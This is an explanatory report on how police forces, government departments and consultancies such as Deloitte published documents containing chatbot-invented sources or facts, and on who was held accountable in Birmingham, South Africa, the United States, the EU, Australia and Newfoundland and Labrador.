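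The MPs accepted that Guildford had not intentionally misled them in his oral evidence. Further evidence suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had initially told him or O'Hara about it. But the MPs understood that people inside the force had disclosed it by 6 January, so both men should have had an accurate briefing. MPs had asked Guildford directly about AI on 1 December, which gave him five weeks to find out. They said his failure to do so showed "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

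A second error in the evidence did not involve AI. O'Hara told the committee on 1 December that members of the local Jewish community had been consulted and had supported the ban. The police had in fact spoken to the Community Security Trust, a Jewish security charity, whose representative had warned them that he did not speak for local people and that a ban would feel like an attack on the Jewish community. O'Hara apologised, and the committee found no evidence that he had meant to mislead it. It was more troubled that the police had given the advisory group a similar impression several times.

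The committee also criticised others. The advisory group had not challenged the police enough, and its members included two councillors who had campaigned against the match. Officials at the Home Office and the culture department had known on 8 October that a ban was likely, but ministers intervened only after the group had announced its advice.

### The Government's reply

The Government replied on 29 April, and the Home Affairs Committee published the reply as a special report. The Government acknowledged concerns about how the police and others had carried out their responsibilities, and accepted the recommendations in part. The Cabinet Office would revise the guidance for advisory groups so that they could challenge evidence better. The committee had asked ministers to consider a way of referring rare, contentious cases upwards, but the Government declined to introduce one before exploring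 how it would work. The committee had also wanted politicians kept off advisory groups. The Government agreed that membership should be based on expertise, but left the choice to councils. It was still working on a special category for matches of national significance.

None of the committee's recommendations mentioned AI. The closest was that the force should promote "transparency and attention to detail". The MPs evidently thought the force had not checked its evidence, and they may have thought a rule about chatbots would be too narrow. The inspectorate has since finished its wider work on advisory groups. It mainly calls for a government review of how public safety at events is organised, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

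### Five people under investigation

Cooke had stressed that he was inspecting the force, not investigating the conduct of individuals. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) is responsible for that, and it opened an investigation in January. By its update of 26 August 2026, it had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence and notified five people that it was investigating their conduct. The notices contain allegations, and the IOPC has yet to decide whether any of the five has a case to answer. It said that a notice does not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

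Three of the five are under investigation for possible gross misconduct, meaning a breach of professional standards serious enough to justify dismissal.

- A staff member who helped to research and compile intelligence for the match allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches, and then did nothing to help keep it out of briefings.
- A senior serving officer who played a lead role in compiling the report allegedly failed to ensure that it was accurate. The officer may also have misrepresented some information in a way that left the report lacking impartiality. The IOPC is examining how the officer handled sensitive intelligence in it as well.
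- Guildford may have had oversight of the report and may have failed to ensure due diligence and the highest level of scrutiny.

The other two, both senior serving officers, are under investigation for possible misconduct, which is less serious. One allegedly oversaw the operation without enough diligence, including in engaging with local Jewish communities, and was not impartial towards Maccabi fans in communications. The other is under investigation over oversight of the report and an alleged lack of balance in references to the fans. The IOPC named only Guildford.

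### Which of them is the accountable one?

Nearly everyone said someone else was responsible for the ban. Foster wrote to the committee that "accountability and liability" lay with the advisory group and that the ban was not a police decision. Guildford also told MPs that the group made the decision. The Government says such groups "do not take binding decisions". The committee held that Birmingham City Council was ultimately responsible because it issues the safety certificate. In the council's *Statement regarding Home Affairs Committee report* (2026), council leader John Cotton welcomed the report and said it had correctly identified the police as "the key drivers of the decision".

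Cotton's description of what happened is more accurate. Cooke wrote that the police made their case so emphatically that the group had little or no choice but to accept it. Legally, though, the certificate was the council's. A supporter who lost a ticket and wanted an explanation would have struggled to find out whom to ask.

Responsibility for the police report should be easier to assign, since one organisation wrote it. The staff member was closest to the error. If the allegation is right, that person knew that some of the material came from a chatbot, may have been the only one able to warn the others, and remained responsible for doing so after passing the work upwards. But a researcher doesn't decide what goes to an advisory group. The committee also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised, which may have discouraged the staff member from mentioning it.

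The officer who compiled the report had more control. A compiler can ask for the source of every statement, leave out any without one, and send the draft back. If one person must answer for a document's accuracy, the compiler is the natural choice, unless someone more senior approved it. Cooke wrote that the report went out "with approval from the most senior level of the force". Seven months later, the IOPC said only that Guildford "may have had oversight" of it.

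That uncertainty is remarkable for such an important document. A signature on the front page, with a line stating what the signatory had checked, would have resolved it. Without one, investigators have had to use emails and minutes to work out who approved what.

The IOPC is asking each person about their own step rather than looking for one culprit, and it has put the researcher, the compiler and the chief constable in the same category of seriousness. This avoids the injustice of blaming only the most junior person, but a staff member who made a bad search and a chief constable who may have approved the result may not deserve equal treatment. The investigation could still distinguish between them. So far, only the chief constable is known to have left his job over the affair.

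### How much difference the chatbot made

The West Ham match probably made almost no difference to the ban. The advisory group first saw the match mentioned in writing on 24 October, after it had already advised the ban based on oral briefings, and Cooke found that those briefings did not include it. The invented match did not involve any violence either. O'Hara reasonably told MPs that the search took place while the police still expected to host the fans, so nobody could have gone looking for the match to justify excluding them. The dates in Guildford's letter support his account of the timing.

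There are two reasons not to dismiss the supposed match's influence on the ban entirely. The commanders had known of the match since September, and Cooke observed that the inaccuracies would have been in their minds when they decided what to recommend. The IOPC has also described the report of 24 October as having "underpinned" the ban. Cooke's chronology rules that out for the original advice, but the report may have underpinned what followed, since the group used it to reconsider the question and the fans stayed excluded.

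Amsterdam is different because the police said that events there had changed their minds. If the committee is right, the letter that the group's chair received on 10 October, six days before the ban, included material from a Copilot query. But the gold commander had already asked for the review of away attendance on 8 October, a week after the call with the Dutch, and the letter came because the chair wanted better reasons for a position the police already held. The chatbot therefore probably strengthened the police case without creating it.

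Cooke attributed only the West Ham match to Copilot, as did Guildford in his letter of 15 January. The committee's evidence on Amsterdam is confidential. Some of the disputed claims could have come from the Dutch commanders, from a misunderstanding of what they said, from Copilot, or from more than one of these. The chief inspector's handwritten notes would have helped to show which.

The police could have made a respectable case for a ban without the false claims. In early September they had received high-confidence intelligence that some people in Birmingham were talking of arming themselves before the match, and the committee accepted that the risk was real. That risk did not necessarily justify a ban. Mann had proposed bringing a small number of fans from London by coach, and Roberts said police in Manchester had once handled Rangers supporters in a similar way. The public heard mostly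 about the conduct of the Maccabi fans and much less about the threats against them. The police report said Maccabi fans had thrown bystanders into a river, when the person who ended up in the water was a Maccabi fan.

The invented match's one large effect was to damage the report's credibility. Anyone could disprove it with a fixture list, while an argument over what happened on a street in Amsterdam can go on for months, particularly when the notes of the key conversation are missing. Kohler asked Guildford whether the invented match revealed the force's whole attitude to evidence, which was a reasonable question given the other errors.

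### The damage done by the wrong explanation

Guildford's answers to MPs caused separate harm, and Copilot had no part in them. Parliament's record of how the match got into the report was false from 1 December to 12 January, and the committee needed a second hearing and a letter to get the truth. MPs also had less reason to trust his other statements, including his probably correct claim that the West Ham error had made little difference.

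Deliberately misleading a committee can be a contempt of Parliament, but the MPs found no intent to mislead, so their main sanction was publicity. None of the allegations the IOPC has described concerns Guildford's evidence to the committee. This may be because parliamentary privilege covers witnesses as well as members, though the IOPC has not said so. His evidence may therefore have damaged his reputation without ever leading to a disciplinary charge.

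The false denial reached Parliament much as the false match had reached the advisory group. Somebody gave Guildford a plausible-sounding explanation, and he passed it on with his own authority added. In December he said "I am told", and in January he relied on a note from his staff. Automation bias might help explain why a researcher trusted Copilot, but it can't explain why a chief constable trusted that note.

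He was in a better position to check the match than anyone who had handled it before him. MPs had told him they suspected AI. The Intelligence Manager's email of 5 September was presumably still in the force's system, so anybody preparing him for the second hearing could have traced the match to it and asked the manager where the information came from.

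## South Africa's AI policy, withdrawn over invented sources

On 10 April 2026 South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published an 86-page draft of what would have been the country's first national policy on AI. Sixteen days later the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it because its bibliography listed academic articles that did not exist. Malatsi said the day after the story broke that a chatbot was probably the source of the error, whereas West Midlands Police took six weeks to admit to MPs that a chatbot was the source of theirs. His admission was unusually quick and full, but it did not settle who else would face consequences for the error or what would happen to the policy.

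### From the drafting team to the Government Gazette

The technology news site ITWeb reports that officials began background work on the policy in 2020 and published a framework in August 2024, after comparing the strategies of several other countries, including Chile. In 2025, the department's lead official on AI policy said that developing the policy was "an act of acknowledging that we don't know enough", according to Daily Maverick's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy after hallucination revelations* (2026).

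The draft had entered the Cabinet approval process by February 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026). Cabinet approved it on 25 March (TechCentral, 2026). On 10 April the department published it in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal, with comments due by 10 June.

The text passed from the drafting officials to the department's internal reviewers, then to the minister's office, then to Cabinet. According to Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, Malatsi said in September that his office's feedback had been "very, very robust" from the first draft onwards. That feedback evidently concerned the policy's proposals, and the bibliography went through unchanged. Nobody has publicly named an official who signed off the references, and quite possibly no one had that job.

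People outside government found the problem within two weeks. According to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, an organisation called Article One wrote to Malatsi on 24 April about problems with the draft, and the news site News24 reported the next day that at least six of the 67 references were fictitious. The fake references were presented as academic journal articles, and some named real researchers. According to TechCentral, News24 found that several of the researchers credited with foundational work had never written on the topics in question. TechCentral also reported that editors of three of the journals confirmed that the articles had never appeared.

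The exact number of invented sources is still unsettled. Malatsi later told MPs that it was "at least up to a maximum of six", as quoted in TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026), which leaves unclear whether six is the minimum or the maximum. The law firm DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026) put the share at 10 per cent or more, which would mean at least seven of the 67 references, since six is only 9 per cent. The department has apparently not published a check of the other 61.

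### What the minister said and did

Malatsi announced the withdrawal on X on Sunday 26 April, in a statement that Fasken's *The hallucinatory irony of it all* (2026) reproduces. He said internal inquiries had confirmed that the draft cited fictitious sources, and that the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included without proper verification. He called the failure "not a mere technical issue" and said it proved the need for vigilant human oversight of AI. Inside Education's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy* reported that he also promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance.

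The department confirmed that the sources were false within two days of Article One's letter. It could have done the same check just as easily in March, when it had 16 days between Cabinet's approval and publication.

In a television interview soon afterwards, Malatsi said that as the executive authority he took responsibility for the lack of robust oversight, according to ITWeb. On 28 April, ITWeb reported, he wrote to the chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees his department. At the time, the African National Congress (ANC), the largest party in the governing coalition, was demanding that he appear before the committee. Malatsi belongs to another coalition party, the Democratic Alliance.

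The draft formally remained in place for almost seven weeks after its withdrawal was announced. Because Cabinet had approved the document, it also had to approve the withdrawal, which it did in early June. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) quotes the minister who announced Cabinet's decision as saying that the draft came out in March, but it came out in April. Malatsi's notice withdrawing the policy "in its entirety" is dated 12 June, according to ITWeb, two days after the deadline for public comments.

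### Who was disciplined

The department placed two officials on precautionary suspension and did not release their names. Its most senior official, director-general Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, told MPs on 26 May that suspension was not a finding of guilt. She expected hearings to begin within weeks and the process to finish within 60 days, Moonstone reported. The investigation was still going on in mid-June, and no outcome appears to have been published by early December.

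Jordan-Dyani said both officials had acknowledged that ChatGPT was used in editing the document. This suggests that they worked on the text and did not merely approve it. If so, the promised consequences have reached the people who drafted the policy, but perhaps not those who were supposed to check it. The department objected that the officials had not disclosed the use of AI and that the references had gone unverified. It said it did not regard using AI as misconduct. The complaint about unverified references applies equally to everyone who handled the draft afterwards.

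A few days before these suspensions, the Department of Home Affairs had suspended two of its own officials. News24 had found that large parts of the reference list in the department's white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees were unverifiable or plainly fictitious, according to Legalbrief's *Officials suspended over AI hallucinations in policy paper* (2026). In this case the officials' ranks are known. One was a director involved in the drafting, and the other was the unit's chief director, who could presumably have sent the draft back. The department also hired two law firms, according to BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy*. One was to manage the disciplinary process, and the other was to review every policy document the department had produced since 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT.

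Cabinet had also approved the white paper. It passed two documents with invented sources within a short time, so its approval evidently gives no assurance about references, and was never designed to. Ministers debate money and policy, and each has reason to assume that the sponsoring department has checked the references.

### What the committee asked

Parliament of South Africa (2026) announced the 26 May hearing as a chance for the department to explain the withdrawal and its disciplinary measures. According to ITWeb, MPs complained that the department's presentation was brief and dwelt on remedies rather than on what had happened. They asked how the document had got through drafting, review and publication, what rules the department had on AI, and whether a human had overseen its use. They also worried that the two officials were scapegoats. The committee's chair, Khusela Sangoni-Diko,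 had already accused Malatsi of looking for a "scape-bot".

Officials had been given a document from Chile, which had to be translated from Spanish, and they used it as background. Jordan-Dyani said the false references came from this document. When Sangoni-Diko asked whether invented sources had really entered South African policy from Chile, Jordan-Dyani would not confirm it and said the matter was still under investigation.

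The two explanations are compatible. The fake references could already have been in the Chilean document, or a chatbot could have introduced them while translating it, though nobody has said what the officials used for the translation. ChatGPT could also have produced them during the editing. When a chatbot edits a passage, it rewrites all of it, including the references, and can turn an incomplete reference into a complete but false one. Using a chatbot to edit a bibliography may therefore be no safer than using it to draft one.

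None of this explains why nobody noticed the invented sources. Malatsi told the committee that there had been no red flags about undeclared AI use, and that the department was vulnerable without systems for detecting it. But a reader can discover that an article is missing from a journal by looking for it, without knowing that a chatbot was involved. The same check works just as well on a reference that an official has garbled by hand.

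He also conceded that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference", and he was blunter in September, in the words that gave Whitehead (2026) its title, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. A minister can't reasonably be expected to look up 67 articles, but he can reasonably refuse to publish until a named official confirms having done so. Malatsi's failure of oversight was that he had nobody to point to except two people who had worked on the text themselves.

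### How far the minister answered for it

South Africa's constitution makes Cabinet members accountable to Parliament both individually and collectively. The minister who withdrew the notice was also responsible for the draft, so it was always clear who was individually accountable for it. This is an advantage over the Birmingham case, in which investigators are still working out who approved the police report.

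Malatsi did most of what accountability requires of a minister. He explained, apologised in effect, withdrew the document and submitted to questions. Some MPs thought he should also have resigned. In the May budget debate, Malebo Kobe said that any minister whose signature was on such a document "would have long resigned", according to Inside Politic. Malatsi was still in office in September. Parliamentary systems have rarely expected ministers to resign over officials' mistakes they did not know about, and there is no evidence that Malatsi knew about these. So far the officials have more at stake than he does, because they may lose their jobs.

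Collective accountability has been almost invisible. Cabinet approved the text, but the questions went to one minister and his department.

### The second draft

Malatsi appointed a panel of seven experts, chaired by Benjamin Rosman, a professor at the University of the Witwatersrand, to review the policy. The members are unpaid and only advise, and the department still does the drafting. MPs asked whether this meant the government lacked the ability to make AI policy by itself. Malatsi said it did not have that ability: "The truth of the matter is we don't."

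The panel is also to check that every reference is genuine, according to The Citizen's *AI policy collapse forces reset*. This is a strange use of eminent volunteers, and it may again make it unclear who is responsible, because officials who know that a professor will check the bibliography have less reason to check it themselves.

No new draft had appeared by early December 2026. In May the department planned to take one to Cabinet in November or December and publish it in January 2027. By late October, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, the plan was to reach Cabinet by March and invite public comment only after that. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reported on 24 November that the officials rewriting the policy had told the committee they had no mandate to brief it on their work,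 and that the committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. The officials' answer was unfortunate because undisclosed drafting methods had caused the earlier damage.

### "Formatting issues" in Washington

The White House took nearly the opposite approach a year earlier. In May 2025 a commission chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in American children, known as the MAHA report after the slogan "Make America Healthy Again". The report contained more than 500 citations. A week later, the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the cited sources did not appear to exist. One was a paper on adolescent anxiety credited to Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, who said she had not written it.

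The press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, attributed the problem to "formatting issues" and said it did not negate the substance of the report. The health department replaced the false references but did not withdraw the report. It announced no suspensions, and no named person took responsibility.

The document itself contained better evidence of AI use here than in South Africa. *The Washington Post* found that some of the web addresses in the footnotes contained a tag that OpenAI's software attaches to citations. The tag indicates that somebody used ChatGPT to compile at least part of the list, though it can't show who wrote the surrounding text. Leavitt referred questions about AI to the health department, whose statement on the errors did not mention AI. In South Africa the main evidence is the two officials' admission, which came out because the department asked them.

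"Formatting" was a poor description even of the known errors, which included citations of studies that don't exist. NOTUS also found that the report had misstated the findings of real studies. The report cited one review as evidence that psychotherapy works better than medication for children, but a co-author of that review said it had not covered psychotherapy.

### ENISA's footnotes

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes surveys of current threats that governments and companies use to plan their defences. Researchers at the Westphalian University of Applied Sciences in Germany checked two of ENISA's 2025 reports and found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of them were wrong. ENISA admitted the errors when *Der Spiegel* asked, and said it had used AI for minor editorial changes.

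ENISA too admitted to using AI for editing but not for drafting, and only after outsiders had checked. This was particularly awkward because the agency advises others on digital security and could have found many of the errors by clicking on the links. However, some of the 26 wrong footnotes could have been bad addresses for pages that did exist, rather than invented sources, so ENISA's 5 per cent is not directly comparable with South Africa's 9 per cent or the MAHA report's just over 1 per cent.

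### What the responses did to each body's standing

The evidence doesn't show that candour helped, and on the surface it suggests the opposite. South Africa's department made the fullest admission and suffered the most visible damage: a hostile hearing, two suspensions, outside supervision and a delay of most of a year. Malatsi accepted that the affair had hurt the credibility of the document and of government policymaking more widely. In August, *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa’s AI policy* (Malisa-van der Walt, 2026) still argued that the new draft would have to win back public trust. The MAHA commission conceded almost nothing and went on to publish its strategy that September.

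But these measures show political trouble rather than a loss of trust. No published poll seems to have measured what South Africans, Americans or Europeans thought of the body concerned before and after its false references came to light. The circumstances also differed too much for a clean comparison. Malatsi faced a committee chaired by a rival party, while Kennedy served under a Republican president whose party controlled both houses of Congress. Opinions of Kennedy were already so divided that seven footnotes were unlikely to change many people's minds. ENISA answers to no electorate, and few members of the public have heard of it. Its standing depends on security specialists, and it is unknown whether they now rely on its reports any less.

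The better argument for candour is that, because Malatsi said AI was the likely cause, MPs could spend their hearing on rules and oversight. In the Birmingham case, MPs first had to establish that a chatbot was involved. The White House's answer closed off that discussion, and the public still doesn't know how the seven sources got into the MAHA report.

### Does a false reference spoil the policy?

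Malatsi told the committee that, until the fakes came to light, much of the draft's substance "had not been widely contested". This is a fair but limited point. The draft proposed, among other things, a National AI Commission and an insurance fund to compensate people harmed by AI. Whether South Africa should have such a fund is a question of cost, fairness and administration that no journal article settles, so someone who supported it on 24 April had little reason to oppose it on 26 April.

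Invented sources weaken the MAHA report more, because it was mainly a diagnosis. It made factual claims about why children are ill, and a claim that cites a non-existent study loses the support that study was meant to provide. The claim may still be true, and the commission could have cited plenty of genuine research on adolescent anxiety. The misread review on psychotherapy does more harm to the report's substance than the invented paper does, because the evidence exists and does not support the claim. ENISA's footnotes are an intermediate case. They mostly support statements about particular incidents and trends. An attack can have happened even if the link to a description of it is dead, but the reader has no working source to verify it.

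The government could have deleted the six invented entries, corrected the sentences that relied on them and continued the consultation. That would have saved South Africa most of a year, and Malatsi himself warned of a prolonged policy vacuum. But the fake entries also cast doubt on the rest of the document, because they showed that someone had used a chatbot without saying so and that nobody had checked the result. On 26 April, neither readers nor the minister could know what else the chatbot had changed in the 86 pages. People who spend time responding to a consultation are entitled to assume that its publisher has read the text carefully. Withdrawal was probably right for that reason, though a few weeks of checking followed by republication might have worked nearly as well.

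Replacing the invented citations could still leave poorly supported claims in the policy. The department has asked the panel to recommend "credible sources to replace fictitious citations", and the American health department did much the same when it swapped in new references. Writing a claim first and then looking for a source that agrees with it lets weak evidence into policy documents, even when no chatbot is involved. If a claim rested on an invented article, the department needs to find out whether the claim is true, and delete it if it can't.

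## Reports that governments bought from consultants

South Africa's government could suspend officials who had worked on its AI policy, but a government that buys a report from a consultancy can't discipline the people who wrote it. Its contract may entitle it to a partial refund, while its own ministers and officials must explain to parliament why they paid for the report and relied on it. Since 2025, outsiders have found false references in three such reports. Australia's federal government paid for two, and the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid for the third.

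### Deloitte's review of automated welfare penalties

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers who do not meet the conditions of their welfare payments. It suspended payments nearly 350,000 times in the first quarter of 2025, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a press release from The Greens, a party that wants the suspensions to stop. The subject is sensitive because an earlier automated scheme, robodebt, unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients.

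In December 2024 the employment department hired Deloitte, one of the world's four largest accounting and consulting firms, to check whether the system worked as intended and whether its code matched the law. The contract was worth about A$440,000. In its final report, dated 4 July 2025, Deloitte described substantial problems and could not assure the government that the system was lawful. The department accepted those findings and still stands by them.

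Three days before that date, an assistant director had sent Deloitte a list of broken links in 11 footnotes. Three links led to a "page not found" message, and the others had a stray space in the address. Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released show that she listed them as "formatting issues". The timetable gave the department until the end of the next day to comment. Someone had checked the footnotes, but a check for broken links can miss an invented book, because its citation usually has no link.

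### Invented books and a judge's invented words

On 22 August a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* asked the department about four references that a welfare academic had spotted. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) names the academic as Christopher Rudge. Two of the references were books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. Deloitte had cited one of them on five pages. A third was an article by Carolyn Adams that nobody could find.

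The fourth reference gave a false title to a real article by Terry Carney. Deloitte cited it to justify a principle of software design, but according to the journalist the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare, so the reference would have been wrong even with the correct title.

Five days later the journalist asked about *Amato v Commonwealth*, a case in which a federal judge made orders in 2019 about a robodebt demand. Deloitte attributed two sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of those orders, but neither the sentences nor the paragraphs exist. Deloitte also misspelled the judge's name and, in three places, gave the case the reference number of an unrelated migration case. In a review of whether a welfare system was lawful, an invented quotation from a judge's orders is a more serious error than an invented textbook, because readers take a judge's words as a statement of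 the law.

The department then checked the references one by one. It could not find several more of the cited articles, and it noted small errors in others, such as a wrong year. The checker corrected the number of an Ombudsman's report in two rows of the spreadsheet but marked the same wrong number as accurate in a third.

The spreadsheet also has a column for Deloitte's references, which appear to be its proposed replacements. It lists a real article by Adams, about the structure of the information commissioner's office, next to her supposed article on personal responsibility in social security. The two subjects seem too different for both articles to support the same sentence. South Africa's department risked a similar mismatch when it asked its experts for sources to replace the fictitious ones.

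### What Deloitte admitted, and to whom

Deloitte gave its fullest explanation in a letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance, which sets the rules for federal purchasing. Deloitte said it had used AI in two ways. The employment department had agreed to the first, in which a tool based on ChatGPT helped analyse the system's computer code.

The second came at the end, when Deloitte's team used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own chatbot, for what it called publishing tasks. The team asked the tools to shorten a summary of the Amato case. It also gave them the source list and draft citations and asked them to complete the citations in a standard style. Deloitte confirmed that the tools had put errors into the citations. It said staff had reviewed the output and corrected some mistakes but missed others.

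The instruction to "complete" the citations probably caused many of the errors, as editing with ChatGPT may have done in South Africa. In both cases, people seem to have seen the editing as clerical work that needs less checking than research.

Deloitte told the Finance Department that it had informed the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations of the cause. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, disputed this in a letter on 8 September, which her department has since released. She wrote that Deloitte's staff had apologised and blamed poor transcription, but had "at no point" told the department that AI was the cause. She added that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

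The public got a less complete account than the Finance Department did. On 26 September Deloitte sent corrected documents with a letter listing the changes. The only addition about AI was a note recording the "agreed use" of the tool for the technical work. This note concerns the use that the department had approved, though *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of a newspaper article, described it as a concession. The false citations came from a separate use that the department had not approved. A reader of the corrected report could easily conclude that the department's own software had produced them.

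Region reported that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations posted the new version on Friday 3 October, as much of the country was starting a long weekend. Region counted more than a dozen errors that had been removed. The department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) called them "a small number of corrections". Deloitte's chief risk officer had directed what the firm called a comprehensive independent review of the documents. Even so, the department had to replace the report again on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections, which it did not specify.

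### How much Deloitte paid back

Rishniw's letter also asked for the return of the final instalment of A$97,587.11 including tax, which was 22 per cent of the fee. She argued that this payment depended on a final report of professional quality. According to the Greens, the Finance Department told a Senate hearing on 8 October that Deloitte had refunded A$97,587.

The refund was about US$64,000 at the exchange rate used in Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025), which converts the contract's full value of A$439,000 to US$289,000. Some accounts, including The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*, put the refund at US$290,000, which is the value of the whole contract.

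Natalie James, the department's most senior official, told senators on 9 October that Deloitte should apologise. Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, did so five days later. Deloitte (2025) acknowledged that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" and took responsibility. In September, the firm had told the Finance Department that staff reviewed the AI output in line with their training and the firm's policies. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the later one is probably more reliable because it reflects worse on Deloitte.

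By December the partner responsible for the report was "retiring" from Deloitte, according to amediadragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), which reproduces an *Australian Financial Review* story. James told senators she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff, but she did not know how many. Deloitte evidently knew which partner was accountable for the work, but the public still does not know the partner's name.

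### A health workforce plan in Newfoundland and Labrador

Deloitte's Canadian firm wrote a plan for easing the shortage of health workers in Newfoundland and Labrador. It ran to 526 pages, Fortune (2025) reported, and the province paid nearly C$1.6 million for it. The government published it in May 2025. On 22 November, a local news site, The Independent, reported that at least four of the research papers the plan cited did not exist or appeared not to.

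Two of the four references supported claims about money. One was to a study of whether it pays to offer nurses incentives to stay in rural areas. Martha MacLeod, one of its supposed authors, said her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for one. The other was to a paper on the cost of recruiting locally. Gail Tomblin Murphy, one of that paper's supposed authors, said it did not exist and that she had worked with only three of the six other people named on it. A third reference linked to a real page on a journal's website, but the article there was about something else.

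In The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, an unnamed Deloitte spokesperson said that AI "was not used to write the report" but was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". The firm accepted full responsibility for the accuracy of its citations and stood by its recommendations.

"Support" could mean that a chatbot tidied existing references, as in Australia, or that someone asked it to find studies for claims already written. Deloitte has not explained which it was, but the titles suggest the second. For example, Deloitte claimed that respiratory therapists had reported more workload and stress because of the pandemic, and cited an invented article whose title matches that claim more closely than real titles usually do: "The impact of COVID-19 on respiratory therapist workload and stress levels in Canada".

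The health department also defends the plan, saying that its lasting value is in a model that forecasts how many workers each occupation will need, and that the false citations did not affect this model. That is a reasonable defence of the model, but a weaker defence of the advice on recruitment and incentives, because the invented studies were cited to show that the advice would save money.

A change of government complicated accountability, because the Liberals had commissioned and published the plan, but by November the Progressive Conservatives were in office and had to answer for it. The new government asked Deloitte to check its own report. *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026) describes internal emails in which officials circulated a draft reply to The Independent marked as approved by the minister, her deputy and "Deloitte". The firm then asked for a small edit.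 The minister, Lela Evans, was not comfortable with the wording and wrote her own. The department says it consulted Deloitte only to confirm the timeline of the review, but the firm was still helping its client answer questions about the firm's own mistakes.

A resident, Chris Bruce, complained to the province's accounting regulator. The regulator decided to investigate, but in May 2026 it told him it had no jurisdiction. The province's contract was with Deloitte Inc., which does management consulting and is not registered with the regulator. The registered accounting firm, Deloitte LLP, had no part in the plan. Bruce pointed out that readers would hardly have known this, because the plan names its author only as "Deloitte" until the last page.

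### The age-verification trial

The most expensive of the three projects also has the least certain explanation. The Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS), a British organisation, ran an A$3.48 million trial of technologies for checking internet users' ages. Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, published the resulting report in 2025 in support of the country's ban on social media for under-16s.

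In August 2026 *The Guardian* found errors in six citations in a chapter on emerging technologies in a report on Australia's social media ban for children. Týden's *Ve zprávě k australskému zákazu sítí pro děti jsou vymyšlené citace* (2026), a Czech account of the newspaper's analysis, reports that some of the DOIs led to articles that did not exist and others to articles different from those cited. A submission to a Senate inquiry had also suggested that AI had invented at least two of the report's citations.

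ACCS at first denied using AI. It later said that it had used ChatGPT to rework and shorten some paragraphs, but it still denies that ChatGPT supplied any content or citations. It also says it always checked that its references were authentic and relevant.

The denial could be honest. People paste the wrong DOI often enough, and six errors do not prove that a chatbot wrote the references. But chatbots also commonly attach a real DOI to the wrong article, as Linardon and colleagues found with GPT-4o. It is also possible, as Deloitte's experience in Australia shows, that a chatbot that was only supposed to edit the text altered the citations. ACCS could help settle this by publishing the chapter as it stood before the editing. If the six citations were correct in that draft, the editing probably introduced the errors. Either way, ACCS's claim that it always checked the references is hard to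 believe for these six.

The errors probably matter little to the trial's main findings, which come from tests that ACCS carried out. They also cannot have influenced Parliament's vote for the ban in November 2024, because Wells published the report after it. Nobody appears to have asked ACCS for a refund.

### Who answers for bought-in work

The supplier is responsible for checking its work and is liable to the client department under the terms of their contract. The department decides whether to accept the report, publish it and act on it, and it answers to parliament for those decisions even though a supplier wrote the report.

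The Australian hearings followed that pattern. The Senate Education and Employment Legislation Committee's *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26* (2025) lists the commissioning of Deloitte and consultants' use of AI among the subjects on which the committee questioned the department in October. The committee returned to Deloitte in December. Officials therefore had to explain in public an error they had not made, while the partner responsible for the report left without being named.

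It was fair to question the department's officials. The report had at least 138 footnotes, and at five minutes each, a junior official could have looked them all up in less than two working days. The department checked every reference only after a newspaper had found the first few fakes. Officials may have thought an earlier check unnecessary because the department was paying a well-known firm A$440,000.

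People affected by a report have little legal claim against the firm that wrote it. In its *Statement of Assurance* (2025), the short companion to the final report, Deloitte wrote that "we accept no duty of care to any other person or entity" than the Australian Government. A disclaimer does not always defeat a lawsuit, but a jobseeker who lost money because of a mistake in the review would find it much easier to challenge the department's decision than to sue Deloitte.

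Errors can also enter a report after the supplier delivers it. Newfoundland and Labrador had a similar scandal over a ten-year education plan. Its two lead authors said the false references had probably entered the text after they submitted it to the government, and the education department later appeared to accept this. Both sides benefit from keeping an exact copy of what the supplier delivered.

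### Clauses on disclosure and checking

Newfoundland and Labrador's 2023 contract with Deloitte contained nothing about AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026). The provincial government's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), a policy issued a month before Deloitte's plan came out, covered consultants and vendors but did not prevent the errors in the plan.

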